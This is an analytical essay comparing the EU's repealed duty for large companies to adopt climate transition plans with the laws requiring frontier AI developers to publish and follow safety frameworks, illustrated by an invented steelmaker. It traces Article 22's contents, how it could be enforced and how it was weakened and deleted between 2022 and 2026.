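# Mandatory Climate Transition Plans as a Model for Corporate AI Risk Plans

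## Corporate plans as a regulatory tool, in climate and in AI

In February 2026 the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), known as the Omnibus directive, removed a requirement that very large companies adopt and carry out a climate transition plan. No company had yet had to comply. Meanwhile, lawmakers were imposing a similar duty on AI developers. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a California law took effect on 1 January 2026 that requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how they manage catastrophic risks, and a similar New York law was signed in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that developers in the EU can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework.

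All of these are plan duties, meaning legal duties on a company to write a forward-looking plan for a risk it creates, and sometimes to carry it out. The EU gave up plan duties for climate just as it and American states were adopting them for AI. Whether they could work for AI depends partly on why they did not last in climate policy and partly on how similar the two risks are.

### Climate transition plans

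A transition plan is a company's published account of how it will change its business to fit a climate goal, including its targets, actions and funding. The goal usually comes from the Paris Agreement, a 2015 treaty in which states agreed to hold global warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. The deleted EU duty used the 1.5 °C figure.

Varden Steel, an invented company, makes five million tonnes of steel a year in coal-fired blast furnaces. The furnaces emit ten million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which count as scope 1 because they are the company's own emissions. The power stations that supply its electricity emit another million tonnes, which count as scope 2. Scope 3 covers emissions from suppliers and from the use of the company's products. For Varden, these come from mining and shipping the ore and coal and from customers' use of the steel,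 and they add four million tonnes.

Varden might promise in its plan to halve its scope 1 emissions by 2035. It would explain how, for instance by shutting two of its four blast furnaces and building electric furnaces that melt scrap. It would also state the cost, perhaps €2 billion, and the source of the money. Each year it would report its progress.

The scopes matter because a company can shift emissions from one to another. Electric furnaces move some of Varden's emissions from scope 1 to scope 2 unless the electricity is clean. If Varden instead closed a furnace and bought raw iron from a blast furnace abroad, its scope 1 emissions would fall and its scope 3 emissions would rise by about as much, with no benefit to the climate.

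The Paris goal applies to the whole world, so nobody can derive Varden's share of the emissions cuts from it. In a talk summarised in VU Amsterdam's *Getting Ready for Climate Transition Plans* (2024), legal scholar Tim Bleeker compared an industry leader that has already taken many green measures with a laggard that has not even replaced its light bulbs. Asking both for the same percentage cut would be unfair, since the laggard can still make all the cheap cuts. The EU law contained no tool for dividing the cuts among companies or sectors.

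The form of that law also explains how the EU could delete the duty before it bound anyone. A directive is an EU law addressed to the member states, which must each pass national rules to achieve its aims. This step is called transposition, and companies generally have nothing to obey until it is done. The Omnibus directive gave the states until 26 July 2028 to transpose what remains of the due diligence directive, the 2024 law that had contained the climate plan duty, and companies will have to follow the national rules only from July 2029. The AI Act is a regulation, the other main kind of EU law, and applies to companies directly.

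### Frontier AI and safety frameworks

Foundation models are AI models that require large amounts of data and computing power to build and can be used in many applications. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "frontier models" only for the most capable foundation models. Its examples, from March 2025, came from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek.

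A law needs a more precise threshold than "most capable". *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal, discussed covering either models that may have capabilities dangerous enough to cause severe harm or any development that aims at new and broad capabilities. The first option ties the rule to its purpose, but someone has to judge how dangerous a model is before anyone knows whether the rule applies to it. California chose a threshold that developers can calculate. Its Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in full in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

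The catastrophic risks covered by SB 53 are much narrower than "AI risk" in ordinary speech, which includes biased hiring software and lost jobs. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

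A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes how it assesses and limits these severe risks. The developer names levels of dangerous ability, says how it will test for them, and commits to precautions if a model reaches one. For example, it might say that if a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, the company will tighten security around the model's files and delay release until its filters reliably block such requests. The major developers published frameworks voluntarily before California made them compulsory.

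### When planning suits a problem

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes three stages at which a regulator can intervene in a firm's work. The regulator can prescribe the technology, for example by ordering every steelmaker to install electric furnaces. It can prescribe the outcome, for example by limiting every steelmaker to one tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. Or it can intervene earlier by requiring each firm to study the problem and draw up its own plan, which the paper calls management-based regulation. The regulator lists what a plan must contain, such as the hazards, the steps against them, staff training and a way to correct mistakes, and leaves the choice of measures to the firm.

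Food safety is one of Coglianese and Lazer's main examples. Inspectors in American meat plants traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require each plant to chart its process, find the points where it can control contamination, set a limit for each point, and write down what it will do if a reading passes the limit. Each plant chooses its own limits. The first AI safety frameworks came two decades after Coglianese and Lazer wrote, but they closely resemble these plans in combining a limit, a test, and a response agreed in advance.

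Prescribing technology works when firms resemble one another and their methods change slowly, while prescribing outcomes works when the regulator can measure them at a reasonable cost. The case for requiring plans is strongest where neither condition holds, because firms know their own operations far better than an inspector could. However, firms may not share that knowledge or use it for the public's benefit, and the hazards that only an insider would notice are often the easiest to leave out of a plan.

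Carbon dioxide fits this test awkwardly. Coglianese and Lazer actually use it as an example of an outcome that is easy to assess, since a regulator can work out emissions from the inputs, with no detector on the chimney. On that reasoning a cap or a carbon price looks like a better tool for Varden's furnaces than a plan does. The argument for a plan then has to rest on other grounds, chiefly that nobody knows the right figure for each firm and that scope 3 emissions arise at a great many other companies. (Coglianese and Lazer do not discuss transition plans; this is an application of their test, as is the comparison with AI.)

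Plans suit frontier AI better than they suit climate. AI catastrophes are rare, so a regulator can tell little from a year without one about whether a developer was careful or lucky. The same is true of chemical accidents, another of Coglianese and Lazer's cases, and no laboratory test can establish that a plant handles its chemicals safely.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the theory to AI. They argue that AI systems vary so much in design and use, and change so quickly, that no single design standard or performance test could cover them, and that a regulator would struggle even to define all the outputs it wants to prevent. Their examples range from self-driving cars to hiring software, but that variety matters less for a small group of companies training broadly similar models. It still matters that the technology changes quickly and that developers know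 more than regulators about their systems. Coglianese and Crum also don't rule out fixed rules where a danger is well understood. A law could require a chatbot to offer crisis line details when a user asks how to harm themselves, and still require its developer to plan for everything else.

### Writing, publishing, carrying out and judging a plan

People often use the term "mandatory plans" without distinguishing four duties that a law can impose separately: to write a plan, to publish it, to carry it out, and to have an outside body judge it adequate.

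The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to study how they could use less and draw up a plan. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but it stays confidential and the firm need not follow it. The hope is that firms, once they have to look, will find changes that pay for themselves.

Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to work out when that bet is sound. C is the cost of planning, and M is the firm's gain or loss from carrying out the plan. The firm learns M only by planning. Before then, it has only an expected value, E(M).

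- If E(M) is greater than C, the firm plans without any law.
- If E(M) is less than C but M turns out to be positive, a duty to write is enough, because the firm will then act in its own interest.
- If M is negative, the firm will shelve its plan unless the expected penalty for doing so exceeds the loss.

Suppose the new furnaces would leave Varden €500 million worse off. With a €1 billion fine and a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected penalty is only €100 million, so Varden keeps its old furnaces. Coglianese and Lazer think that in the most common case, firms probably lack the motive either to plan or to act, so the law has to require both and the regulator has to be able to check both.

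Requiring firms to carry out their plans, without requiring them to write any, can discourage planning. In one of their examples, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, which makes planning worth $100,000 to it on average. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover something that helps only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to do it at a cost of $2 million, the average becomes a loss of $100,000 and the firm prefers not to plan. A firm that is required to plan has a similar reason to include only cheap measures. By the same logic, a law that makes voluntary AI frameworks binding gives developers a motive to promise less in them.

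Publication lets investors, journalists, rivals and courts see what a company has promised. Disclosure can also be the only duty. In 2026 the EU deleted its requirement for companies to have a climate transition plan. Companies under its separate reporting directive must still disclose information about a plan if they have one, according to JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*. Rules also differ on who receives the information. Signatories of the EU's AI code must supply their frameworks to a regulator, the AI Office, whereas large developers in California must post theirs online.

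The Californian statute combines three of the four duties in a single phrase. In AGORA's copy, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. No agency has to approve the framework, so a company can meet all three duties with a weak plan. Varden, for example, would meet them by publishing a plan to cut its emissions by 1% by 2050 and then making that cut.

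Only an adequacy review, in which an outside body judges whether a plan is good enough and not just whether it exists and is complete, would catch this. Regulators can do this review before or after a firm starts using its plan. Canada requires fish processors to get their food safety plans approved before using them, while in the United States inspectors review the plans once they are in use. Advance approval takes more staff as the number of firms grows. It is hard to imagine for one American rule on chemical accidents, which covers more than 15,000 facilities. With only a few frontier AI developers, it is at least feasible, provided the regulator can hire people who understand the plans.

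The reviewer also needs a standard to judge by, and Coglianese and Lazer see no easy way to set one. If the rule asks only for "appropriate" measures, an inspector has almost nothing to enforce. If it lists every measure, it prescribes the technology, and firms lose the freedom that was the reason for asking them to plan. Private auditors can do some of the regulator's work, but they have a reason to be lenient if the firm selects and pays them.

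Evidence on how these duties work in practice comes from statutes and their drafting history, court judgments, and shareholder lawsuits and votes. It also comes from audits and statistical studies of climate plans, the record of compliance with AI safety frameworks, and economic theory on where regulated activity moves.

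## What Article 22 of the EU due diligence directive required

Article 22 took up little more than a page of the European Union's due diligence directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Most of the directive concerns companies' duty to look for and address human rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and supply chains. Article 22 required companies to "adopt and put into effect" a climate transition plan. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2024) reads this phrase as two separate obligations. The directive contained fairly exact rules on adopting a plan but very few on putting it into effect.

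### Companies covered

The duty covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €450 million, the parent companies of groups that size, and some smaller franchise businesses. It also covered non-EU companies with more than €450 million of turnover inside the EU, however many people they employed. The European Commission's *Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Frequently asked questions* explains that foreign companies had no employee threshold because authorities would have found it very hard to check their headcount. It estimates that the duty covered about 6,000 EU companies and 900 foreign ones. Article 22 did not limit a foreign company's plan to its European business.

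Banks and insurers needed plans too, although the directive exempted their services to clients from its due diligence rules. A bank that lent to Varden Steel would not have had to investigate how Varden treated its workers, but it might have had to set a target that covered Varden's emissions, because emissions that a loan finances count towards the lender's scope 3 emissions.

If Varden had 10,000 employees and a turnover of €4 billion, it would have been in the first group of companies required to comply, in July 2027 under the original timetable.

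### What the plan had to contain

The plan had to aim to ensure, "through best efforts", that the company's business model and strategy were compatible with a sustainable economy, the 1.5 °C limit and the EU's climate law. That law commits the EU to cut its emissions by at least 55% by 2030 and to become climate-neutral by 2050. Baker McKenzie notes that many existing corporate plans aimed only for 2 °C.

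If Varden still burns coal in 2050 and releases the carbon dioxide, it is clearly not compatible with a climate-neutral Europe. It is much harder to say how many furnaces the steelmaker should have closed by 2035, because the law did not divide the cuts among companies.

Article 22 also mentioned the company's exposure to coal, oil and gas, but in a phrase without a verb at the end of a long sentence. Recital 73, one of the numbered explanations at the front of the signed text (the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), clarifies that the plan should address this exposure where relevant.

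The plan had to include targets for 2030 and for every fifth year up to 2050. Varden's promise to halve its scope 1 emissions by 2035 would have covered one of these five dates. The plan also needed, "where appropriate", absolute targets for each significant category of scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions. An absolute target limits total tonnes, whereas an intensity target limits tonnes per unit of output. Varden's furnaces emit two tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel. If Varden halved that figure and doubled its production, it would meet an intensity target and still emit ten million tonnes a year. Baker McKenzie takes the repeated "where appropriate" to mean that companies had some discretion, subject to the regulator's scrutiny.

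Targets had to be based on "conclusive scientific evidence". Recital 73 defines this as independently validated evidence consistent with the 1.5 °C limit as defined by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Companies also had to take into account the recommendations of the EU's scientific advisory board on climate change.

The other required contents concerned how the company would reach its targets:

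- It had to describe its "decarbonisation levers", meaning its main ways of cutting emissions, and the key actions it planned. For Varden the lever is the switch from coal to electricity, and the actions are closing two blast furnaces and building electric ones. Where appropriate, the description had to include changes to the company's products, such as dropping grades of steel that it cannot make from scrap.
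- It had to explain and quantify the investment and funding behind the plan. Varden would have had to state the €2 billion and its source, though Article 22 did not require it to have secured the money.
- It had to describe the role of its management and supervisory bodies. A description was enough, and the article did not make any director personally responsible for the plan.

Every 12 months the company had to update the plan and describe its progress towards the targets. The text did not require the company to report progress on the plan's actions or spending. In 2031, Varden could have reported that its emissions had not changed since 2030 without explaining why it had not ordered the furnaces. The European Commission reads the duty slightly more broadly, as a duty to update the plan "including the actions to reach the targets".

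### Plans that companies had already reported

Most companies under Article 22 also came under the reporting directive, which requires large companies to publish sustainability information. To avoid duplicate work, Article 22 treated a company that reported a transition plan under that directive as having met its obligation to adopt one. The same applied to a subsidiary covered by its parent's reported plan. Baker McKenzie calls this a sort of safe harbour, and an incentive to follow the reporting directive's much more detailed rules on what a plan must contain.

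Reporting a plan satisfied only a company's obligation to adopt one, as Rocha notes in *The EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*. The company still had to put the plan into effect and update it each year, according to Recital 73.

It is less clear whether the rule also protected a badly designed plan. Article 22 treated the company as having adopted "a transition plan" of the kind it had just described, with targets and funding. On one reading, a reported plan therefore also met the article's design requirements. The recital gives this reading some support, because it justifies the rule on the ground that the two laws should require the same content. On the other reading, the rule established only that a plan existed, and an authority could still object to its content. The difference would have mattered a great deal, because design was one of the few things the directive expressly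 required authorities to check.

### Obligations of means and of result

Lawyers in continental Europe distinguish between an obligation of result and an obligation of means. A courier who agrees to deliver a parcel has an obligation of result, so if the parcel is lost, the sender only has to prove that it did not arrive. A surgeon usually has an obligation of means, which is a duty to make a proper effort, so if the patient dies, the family has to show that the surgeon did the work badly.

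Recital 73 describes the plan requirements as "an obligation of means and not of results". It says that authorities should consider a company's progress and the complexity of the transition, and that a company may miss its targets where reaching them is "no longer reasonable". Read literally, the recital applies to adopting a plan as well as to carrying it out. On that reading, Varden could have defended having no plan by arguing that it had tried hard to write one.

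In *The Shell Case and the Corporate Climate Transition Plan Obligation*, published by BIICL, a London institute for comparative law, Elbert de Jong, a professor of private law at Utrecht University, instead treats adopting a plan with reduction targets as an obligation of result. Whether the targets are sufficient and whether the company carries them out are matters of best effort. This fits the wording of the article better than the literal reading of the recital does, because "best efforts" qualifies the aim of compatibility with 1.5 °C, while the list of contents opens with an unqualified "shall contain". It also makes practical sense, since a company controls whether it writes a plan but not the price of clean electricity.

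The table extends de Jong's split to the parts of Article 22 that the BIICL analysis does not classify.

| Part of Article 22 | Kind of obligation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a plan | Result | The plan exists or it does not |
| Include targets for 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2050 | Result | A reader can check for them |
| Include absolute targets for scopes 1, 2 and 3 | Result, but only "where appropriate" | The company can argue that another kind of target suits it |
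| Set targets that are good enough for 1.5 °C | Means | The plan "aims to ensure, through best efforts" |
| Describe actions, funding and the role of the boards | Result for their presence, means for their quality | The list of contents is mandatory, the aim behind it is not absolute |
| Put the plan into effect | Means | Recital 73 |
| Update the plan and report progress every 12 months | Result | The deadline passes with or without an update |

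### Four breaches by Varden Steel

The directive required each member state to appoint an independent authority to supervise companies. The authority could investigate, order a company to act, and impose fines, after giving the company time to put things right where possible. Each state had to set its maximum fine at no less than 5% of worldwide turnover, which is at least €200 million for Varden, though the authority could fine less in a given case. Anyone with objective grounds to believe a company was in breach could submit a "substantiated concern", and the authority had to assess it and give reasons for the outcome. Those with a legitimate interest in the matter could ask a court to review what the authority had done.

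If Varden adopts no plan, it breaches an obligation of result, and an authority can establish the breach without climate expertise. The authority could order Varden to adopt a plan and fine it for the delay. Writing a plan costs far less than €200 million, so the threat of a fine would probably be enough. De Jong thinks a court could also order a company to adopt a plan by a set date, at least in the Netherlands, where civil law allows such a claim.

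Now suppose Varden publishes a plan that describes its electric furnaces and their cost but contains no targets. Another law firm, Freshfields, thinks the authority checks only that a plan exists and contains certain mandatory elements. Even that check would catch the missing targets. Varden's best defence would be that it had reported the plan under the reporting directive. The authority would then have to decide whether a plan without targets complied with that directive, because the safe harbour applied only to plans reported in accordance with it.

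The outcome is much less certain when the targets are weak. Suppose Varden promises to cut its emissions by 5% by 2030, with further steps up to 30% by 2050. The plan is complete because it covers all five dates, so the dispute is about whether it reflects Varden's best efforts. The authority had a basis for acting, because the directive obliged it to supervise the plan's "design" against requirements that included the 1.5 °C aim and the scientific evidence. This was the closest Article 22 came to an adequacy review, and Baker McKenzie assumed that companies could face fines for an inadequate plan.

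The authority would still have needed a standard, and de Jong sets out two ways of finding one. The stricter approach starts from the general figures of the IPCC and the EU's advisers, and requires a company to give compelling reasons for any departure from them. The EU's advisory board recommended a cut of 90–95% by 2040 compared with 1990, so Varden would need compelling reasons for its 30% target. Under the more lenient approach, companies set their own targets, which need only be "consistent with" the science. Varden might then defend its target with a study showing that scrap and clean power are in short supply.

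De Jong suggests two further tests. Under the first, a company may not lower its own targets over time, but this would not address targets that were low from the start. The second draws on the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a serious danger does not excuse inaction. A company fails this test if it uses scientific uncertainty as an invalid reason for not cutting emissions enough. That would help against Varden if its scrap study were a pretext, but it would not establish what the target should be.

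Finally, suppose that Varden sets a good target, to halve its scope 1 emissions by 2035, but cuts them by only a tenth. Missing the target is not a breach in itself. If Varden ordered the furnaces on time and the grid operator connected them four years late, Varden probably made a proper effort. If it never ordered them and paid the €2 billion to its shareholders, it did not. The more likely cases fall between these extremes, such as a board that postpones the order twice because steel prices have fallen. Baker McKenzie observed in 2024 that the precise standard for best efforts had not yet been established.

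It was also unclear who could act on this last breach. The article on supervisory powers required states to have their authorities supervise the plan's "adoption and design", but did not mention its implementation. The European Commission likewise mentions sanctions for companies that fail to adopt a plan with the required content or to update it, but not for companies that fail to carry it out. However, another article required states to appoint authorities to supervise compliance with Article 22 as a whole, and the power to fine covered any breach of the national laws that implemented the directive. Recital 73 also refers to authorities supervising "at least" adoption and design. A state could therefore have given its authority the power to check implementation, but the directive did not require this.

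Even an authority with that power might not have changed Varden's mind. In the earlier example, the new furnaces left the company €500 million worse off, so a single fine of €200 million would cost it less than carrying out the plan, even if it were certain to be caught. This comparison isn't conclusive, because states could set a higher ceiling and an authority could follow a fine with an order and further fines. But a penalty large enough to make companies write plans may still be too small to make them carry those plans out.

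### Claims by private parties

People harmed by climate change could not have used the directive's civil liability article to claim damages for any of the four breaches. That article required states to make companies liable for damage if they intentionally or negligently failed in their duties under Articles 10 and 11 to prevent or end harm. It did not list Article 22. A claimant might have argued that greenhouse gases were "harmful emissions" covered by those due diligence duties, but that claim would not have concerned the plan. The claimant would also have had to show that Varden's emissions caused the damage.

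The directive left stricter national liability rules in place. It also required states to let claimants seek court orders against breaches of the national laws that implemented it. However, this provision is in the article on damages and may have had no wider scope than the rest of that article. Private enforcement of the plan duty would therefore have depended mainly on national law. De Jong expected Dutch courts to hear such claims and countries to differ.

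### A duty that never applied

The text of Article 22 is good evidence of what the EU's lawmakers agreed to and what they left open. A reader can tell without a court case that the liability article omitted the plan duty, and that the directive gave authorities a clearer mandate over the design of plans than over their implementation. Someone drafting a similar duty for AI developers could correct both problems from the text alone.

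How strict the duty was in practice would have depended on 27 national laws, the authorities applying them and Commission guidance due in July 2027. A review scheduled for 2030 was to consider whether to revise the rules on designing, adopting and carrying out plans, and the authorities' powers over them. The EU deleted Article 22 before either date, so no authority had to decide whether a steelmaker's 30% was its best effort. The closest evidence on how a judge handles that kind of question comes from France, where an older law requires companies to write and carry out a different kind of plan.

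## How the EU plan duty was weakened and then deleted, 2022 to 2026

The EU created the climate plan duty between 2022 and 2024 and removed it between 2025 and 2026. Both times, the European Commission proposed a law, and then the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, each settled a position and negotiated a common text. The successive drafts are good evidence of which parts of the duty lawmakers resisted, but not of whether it would have cut emissions, because it never applied to any company.

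| Text | What a company had to do | Link to the climate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission draft, February 2022 | Adopt a plan | Ensure that the business is compatible with 1.5 °C |
| Council draft, November 2022 | Adopt a plan, including implementing actions and financial plans | The same, plus climate neutrality by 2050 |
| Due diligence directive, 2024 | Adopt a plan and put it into effect | Aim for compatibility through best efforts |
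| Commission proposal, February 2025 | Adopt a plan that includes implementing actions | Unchanged |
| Council draft, June 2025 | Adopt a plan that outlines implementing actions | Aim to "contribute to" the Paris goal through reasonable efforts |
| Parliament's position, November 2025, and Omnibus directive, February 2026 | Nothing | None |

### How "put into effect" came and went

Arons and Lokin (2023), two law professors at Utrecht University, compared the first two drafts. The Commission's draft, then numbered Article 15, required large companies to adopt a plan "to ensure" that their business was compatible with limiting global warming to 1.5 °C. It did not mention best efforts, and Arons and Lokin read it as requiring a result. But a company needed emissions targets only if climate change was a principal risk for its operations or a principal impact of them, and the draft set no dates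 for those targets.

The Commission also wanted companies to take the plan into account when they set directors' bonuses, if those bonuses already depended on strategy and sustainability. Member states strongly opposed this, the Council removed it, and it did not return in the 2024 text.

Neither 2022 draft required companies to carry out their plans. The 2024 directive added that duty, along with fixed target dates, but weakened the climate goal to a best-efforts obligation. It was therefore stricter than the Commission's first draft about what companies had to do, though less strict about the results they had to achieve.

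On 26 February 2025, seven months after the directive entered into force, the Commission proposed removing the words "put into effect". Companies would instead adopt a plan that included implementing actions, which was close to the Council's wording of 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a negotiating draft from June 2025, kept this change and explained that the wording should match the reporting directive, which already used the phrase "implementing actions".

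### Whether a plan with implementing actions would still bind

Suppose Varden Steel's plan includes ordering electric furnaces in 2031, but Varden never orders them. Under the 2024 wording, Varden has failed to put its plan into effect unless it can show that it made a proper effort. Under the 2025 wording, it can answer that the law required it to adopt a plan that included the order, and that it did so when its board approved the plan.

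The drafting history supports Varden. Lawmakers deleted one of the two verbs, presumably to remove the duty it imposed. In addition, the reporting directive, which the Commission wanted to match, governs what companies publish, not how they operate.

There is also a case that the duty still required companies to carry out their plans. The plan had to aim to make the company's business model compatible with 1.5 °C, and writing a plan does not by itself change a business model. The Council's draft refers to actions "planned and taken" and calls the requirement a "behavioural duty". It also defines reasonable efforts as the steps a diligent person would take "to achieve the targets set in the transition plan", which makes little sense if a company may set targets and then ignore them. An authority could have argued that a plan Varden never meant to carry out lacked the required aim.

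This argument would work against a sham, such as if board minutes showed that Varden had already decided to pay the €2 billion to its shareholders. It would be much weaker against a board that adopted the plan in good faith and later lost interest, especially since Varden could use an annual update to move the order to 2036. The change would therefore probably have removed most of the practical duty to carry out plans, though lawyers could still have argued that some duty remained. Arons and Lokin had already considered very similar wording and treated it as an open question whether an adopted plan bound the company that wrote it.

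### The Council's compromise

The EU first gave itself time to renegotiate by delaying the due diligence directive. On 14 April 2025, the Council of the EU adopted a law that postponed the directive's transposition deadline and first phase by one year, according to its press release *Simplification* (2025).

The governments disagreed about what to do with Article 22. In the note that accompanies the June draft, the Council's secretariat reports that several delegations wanted to keep its obligations and several others wanted to delete it. The compromise kept a duty to adopt a plan and weakened nearly everything around it:

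- Companies would make "reasonable efforts" instead of best efforts, and their business would only have to "contribute to" the Paris goal. The article no longer mentioned 1.5 °C.
- The dated targets, the funding figures and the description of the boards' role became optional.
- Authorities would supervise only whether a company had adopted a plan. They could advise on its design and implementation if the company asked.
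- Plans would be voluntary for the first two years, until July 2031.

These changes fit together poorly because the draft measured a company's efforts against the targets in its plan but no longer required the plan to include targets. Varden could probably have complied by writing a few pages about electric furnaces, without giving a target or a price.

The Council tried to fix one fault in the 2024 law, which had not divided the necessary emissions cuts among companies or sectors. It accepted that a single company finds it hard to translate a global goal into steps for its own business, and it wanted the Commission's guidelines to cover emissions pathways for each sector. Those pathways might have given an authority some basis for judging a steelmaker's plan, but the same draft removed the authority's power to judge the plan's design.

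### Parliament's vote and the final text

Parliament went further than weakening the plan duty and voted to delete it from its negotiating position. On 22 October 2025, the full Parliament refused to send its legal affairs committee's version into negotiations, according to the timeline in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD)*. On 13 November, it adopted the position without the duty by 382 votes to 249, with 13 abstentions. The centre-right European People's Party voted with the far right, which the Centre calls unprecedented. The vote does not measure opposition to climate plans alone, because the package also cut the number of companies under both directives.

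Negotiations with the Council began on 18 November and ended overnight on 8–9 December. Parliament's position on climate plans prevailed. Parliament approved the deal on 16 December, and the Council followed on 24 February 2026. The directive was published on 26 February and entered into force on 18 March, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026).

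By the time the directive was adopted, governments had stopped arguing about the plan duty, at least in the formal record. The Council of the EU's *Draft Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) collects the statements that member states entered in the minutes, and none of them mentions climate plans. The Czech Republic could not support the text as a whole and wanted sustainability reporting to be voluntary. France welcomed the revision, and Germany, with Dutch support, asked for clarification of a due diligence rule.

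The European Union gives its reasons for the repeal in two sentences in recital 47 of the final directive. According to the recital, the climate plan provisions were "deemed to be disproportionate", mainly because of the administrative burden they would place on companies and their supervisors. It adds that the provisions might have created legal uncertainty and that repeal will "streamline obligations". The recital does not identify who made that judgment or what benefit they weighed against the burden.

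The directive removes the plan duty with the provision "Article 22 is deleted". It also removes the later review of the climate rules, which would have been the natural time to reconsider them. Member states remain free to pass their own climate laws, so a national plan duty is still possible.

What is left of the due diligence directive applies to far fewer companies. An EU company now has to have more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and a foreign company needs more than €1.5 billion of turnover inside the EU. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* puts the reduction at about 70%. Estimates of the number left differ:

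- The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cites a count by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, of 2,907 companies. They belong to 1,447 corporate groups, a third of which have their headquarters outside the EU.
- Frank Bold's *Final Omnibus 1 agreement*, from a public-interest law organisation, estimates roughly 1,600 companies across the EU.

Varden, with 10,000 employees and a turnover of €4 billion, is still large enough to be covered by the directive. It will have to look for human rights abuses among its ore suppliers, but the directive no longer requires it to have a climate plan.

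In the second round, lawmakers first attacked the duty to carry out a plan, then outside judgment of its quality, and finally the duty to write one. The reporting directive still requires companies that have a plan to publish it. The order of these attacks suggests that opponents objected more to having to act, or to having an authority judge their plans, than to the paperwork. If AI laws met the same kind of opposition, the clauses most at risk would be those that make developers follow their frameworks or let an outside body assess them. This is an inference from the EU drafts, which do not deal with AI, and AI developers may have other priorities.

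### Arguments about cost and overlap

The cost argument began well before the recital. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that called the due diligence rules a major source of regulatory burden. EU leaders then asked for a cut of at least 25% in reporting requirements. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cites both. However, the business complaints it describes about the due diligence directive concern long and complex supply chains, the knock-on effect on small suppliers, and liability. These complaints are mainly about due diligence and would be just as strong without Article 22.

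The new thresholds also weaken the cost argument, because the companies still covered are, in the directive's words, those with "the greatest resources to implement due diligence diligently". Under the Council's compromise, authorities would have had little to do beyond checking that each of these companies had a plan. Cost is therefore a much better argument against the 2024 duty than against the compromise. A more convincing objection to the compromise is that it would have achieved too little to justify even a small cost.

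Arons and Lokin argued in 2023 that the text of the reporting directive already seemed to require companies to have a plan, and that if it did, the plan duty in Article 15 was largely redundant. They acknowledged that one of the reporting directive's recitals, which refers to "any plans they may have", suggests otherwise.

The Council disagreed in its June 2025 draft. It wanted to keep the duty to adopt a plan because the reporting directive contains no such duty. It also reviewed the other EU laws that require climate plans and found that none imposed an equivalent duty. Some cover a single installation, such as one of Varden's steelworks, while others require banks and insurers to plan for financial risks to themselves. Linklaters and Clifford Chance both read the final law as the Council did. Article 22 overlapped with the reporting directive for companies that already had a plan, but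 only Article 22 would have required other companies to adopt one.

### Legal uncertainty and the scholars' letter

The complaint about legal uncertainty had more substance, because the meaning of "best efforts" was still unsettled. Critics disputed whether deleting the duty would reduce that uncertainty.

Bennini, Bartolacelli, Gözlügöl and colleagues (2025), a group of 51 legal scholars, argued that it would do the reverse. They published their open letter, *Legal Scholars*, ten days after Parliament's vote.

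The first concerns states. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that a state may be responsible under international law if it fails to take the measures needed to limit emissions by private companies. The scholars conclude that removing Article 22 would expose the EU and its members to litigation, and that a weakened version could also be challenged. ClientEarth's *The Omnibus I Negotiations in light of the ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2025), a briefing from an environmental law charity, went further, arguing that any removal or dilution would put the EU and its members in breach of international law. That seems too strong. The court's opinion is not binding, and a duty to regulate emissions diligently does not obviously require keeping one particular law. The EU also regulates emissions through a carbon market that covers steelworks and power stations. The scholars' more cautious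 claim, that repeal adds to the legal risk, is easier to defend.

Their second argument is that companies that followed Article 22 would have had a clearer way to show they were meeting their own responsibility to cut emissions. Courts have begun to recognise this responsibility, and the scholars count at least seven pending European cases similar to the Dutch one against Shell. Without the article, each national court has to work out the standard for itself. The argument is plausible, but Article 22 would also have given claimants a new duty to sue over, at least where national law allowed it. The letter gives no estimate of which effect would be larger.

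The scholars asked the EU to preserve the duty to put plans into effect, the best efforts standard, full compatibility with the Paris Agreement, the mandatory contents, and supervision of plans from their adoption through to their progress. This list closely matches what the Council had weakened. On supervision, however, the scholars asked for more than the 2024 directive had clearly provided.

ClientEarth raised a further problem in *CSDDD after the Omnibus I* (2026). A company that publishes a plan and does not act on it may face claims that it misled the public. Deleting the duty to act does not remove that risk, and a cautious company could avoid it by having no plan.

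### Competitiveness and foreign pressure

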